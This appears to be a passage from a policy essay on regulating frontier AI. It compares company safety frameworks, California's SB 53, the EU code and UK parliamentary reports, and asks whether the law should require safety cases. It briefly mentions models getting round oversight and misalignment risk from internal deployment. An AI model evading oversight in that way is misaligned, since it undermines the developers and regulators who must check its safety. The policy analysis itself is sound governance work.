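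*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check and use to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

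A law that enforces a company's published promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic had created a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal deployment. OpenAI also has two documents. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that practices going beyond the law remained in its Preparedness Framework. The processes in OpenAI's compliance document apply to its released models, but they apply to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting round oversight. Larch's first six months might therefore receive much less legal scrutiny than its later sale, even though internal use could carry more risk from misalignment.

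The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Claim | Argument | Outside review | If the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Misalignment risks are acceptable | Once a model crosses a threshold | Expert feedback | Company promised to hold the model back |
| Anthropic, version 3 | The company's estimate of the risk | In regular reports | In some circumstances | No promise to stop alone |
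| Google DeepMind | Risk is manageable | Once a model reaches a critical level | Internal body decides | No general release |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Training can safely continue | Yes, plus a dissent report | Access for auditors | Any senior reviewer can stop the run |
| EU code | Systemic risks are acceptable | Yes | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Possible fines or restrictions afterwards |
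| SB 53 | None specified | Only summaries of assessments | Company discloses any that took place | Fines only for breaking the law |

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Four correspond closely to the columns of the table: nobody has defined the acceptable level of risk, developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release, nobody independently verifies their claims, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models. The committee points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

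Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One was independent verification by experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation, and they don't yet require anything of developers.

### The burden of proof as a rule

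When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof can settle a decision, as it did the night before the Challenger launch. The offshore rules put that burden on the operator, who cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. None of the AI laws above is as strict. The EU code puts the burden of giving reasons on the developer but lets it release the model before anyone has accepted them. In California, a model can go on sale unless another law prevents it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress might have moved the burden further towards the government. Calvin thought it would set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company's models.

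A rule also has to specify how sure the developer must be, and who decides. Google DeepMind's framework puts the burden of proof on the staff who want to release a model, but the company itself judges whether they have met it. The Commons committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about which risks society should accept. A regulator could then reject a safety case because the remaining risk is too high, even if the argument is sound.

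### Should the law require safety cases?

The usual argument for a mandate starts from the fact that developers know the most about their models. Larch's developer has the training records, the monitoring logs and the model itself, and can quickly run a missing test, while a regulator would have to ask for all of this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another report from the British Parliament, argues that the people best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to their customers. The report is about AI harms in general, but the same reasoning supports making developers justify a release.

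A duty to argue for safety also adapts to new risks better than a checklist does. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer with a duty to show that its testing was safe would have had to address the new hazard even before anyone amended the rules. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

Another reason is competition. Companies are reluctant to stop alone, but they would lose less by stopping if the same rule bound their rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass, which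 are the points companies are most likely to dispute.

The strongest practical objection is that too few people could judge the arguments. The Commons committee warns that the government can't manage AI safety without people who have the right skills, and Singer and colleagues think California needs more capacity for evaluation. The careers of their report's contributors show how small the field is. By the time the report appeared, one writer had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency management office, and an adviser to OpenAI. Experts who move between companies and government know the technology well, but they may hesitate to reject the work of a company that might later employ them.

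Reviewers also need to see the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, raised Anthropic's redaction of METR's findings with Burnham. Experts embedded in a company could see more of the evidence than METR's readers could, but a law would still have to settle what those experts may publish and whether the company can remove them.

A mandate may also reward persuasive writing. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept one in ten safety cases for dangerous models, and a developer can rewrite and resubmit a rejected one. If each attempt gets a fresh review, a dangerous model has about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting through within five attempts, even if the developer changes only the writing. Keeping the same reviewers would help, as would refusing a resubmission unless the developer has changed the system or gathered new evidence.

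Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases that are written after training, with no record of design decisions. If regulators accepted such cases, developers would have little legal incentive to write better ones.

Governments could instead collect more of the evidence themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks them for common transparency rules and for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Public testers would depend less on how well a company writes, but they would need many of the same scarce experts. They would still have to explain why a good result in their tests means the model is safe to use.

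The Commons committee thinks no single approach is enough, and it also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A court could apply this duty after an accident by judging whether the developer had done enough, without having read a safety case beforehand. That might work well for common harms that money can compensate. After a catastrophe, the court's judgement would come too late, so a duty to prevent one would need some way of checking the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe before it is in use.
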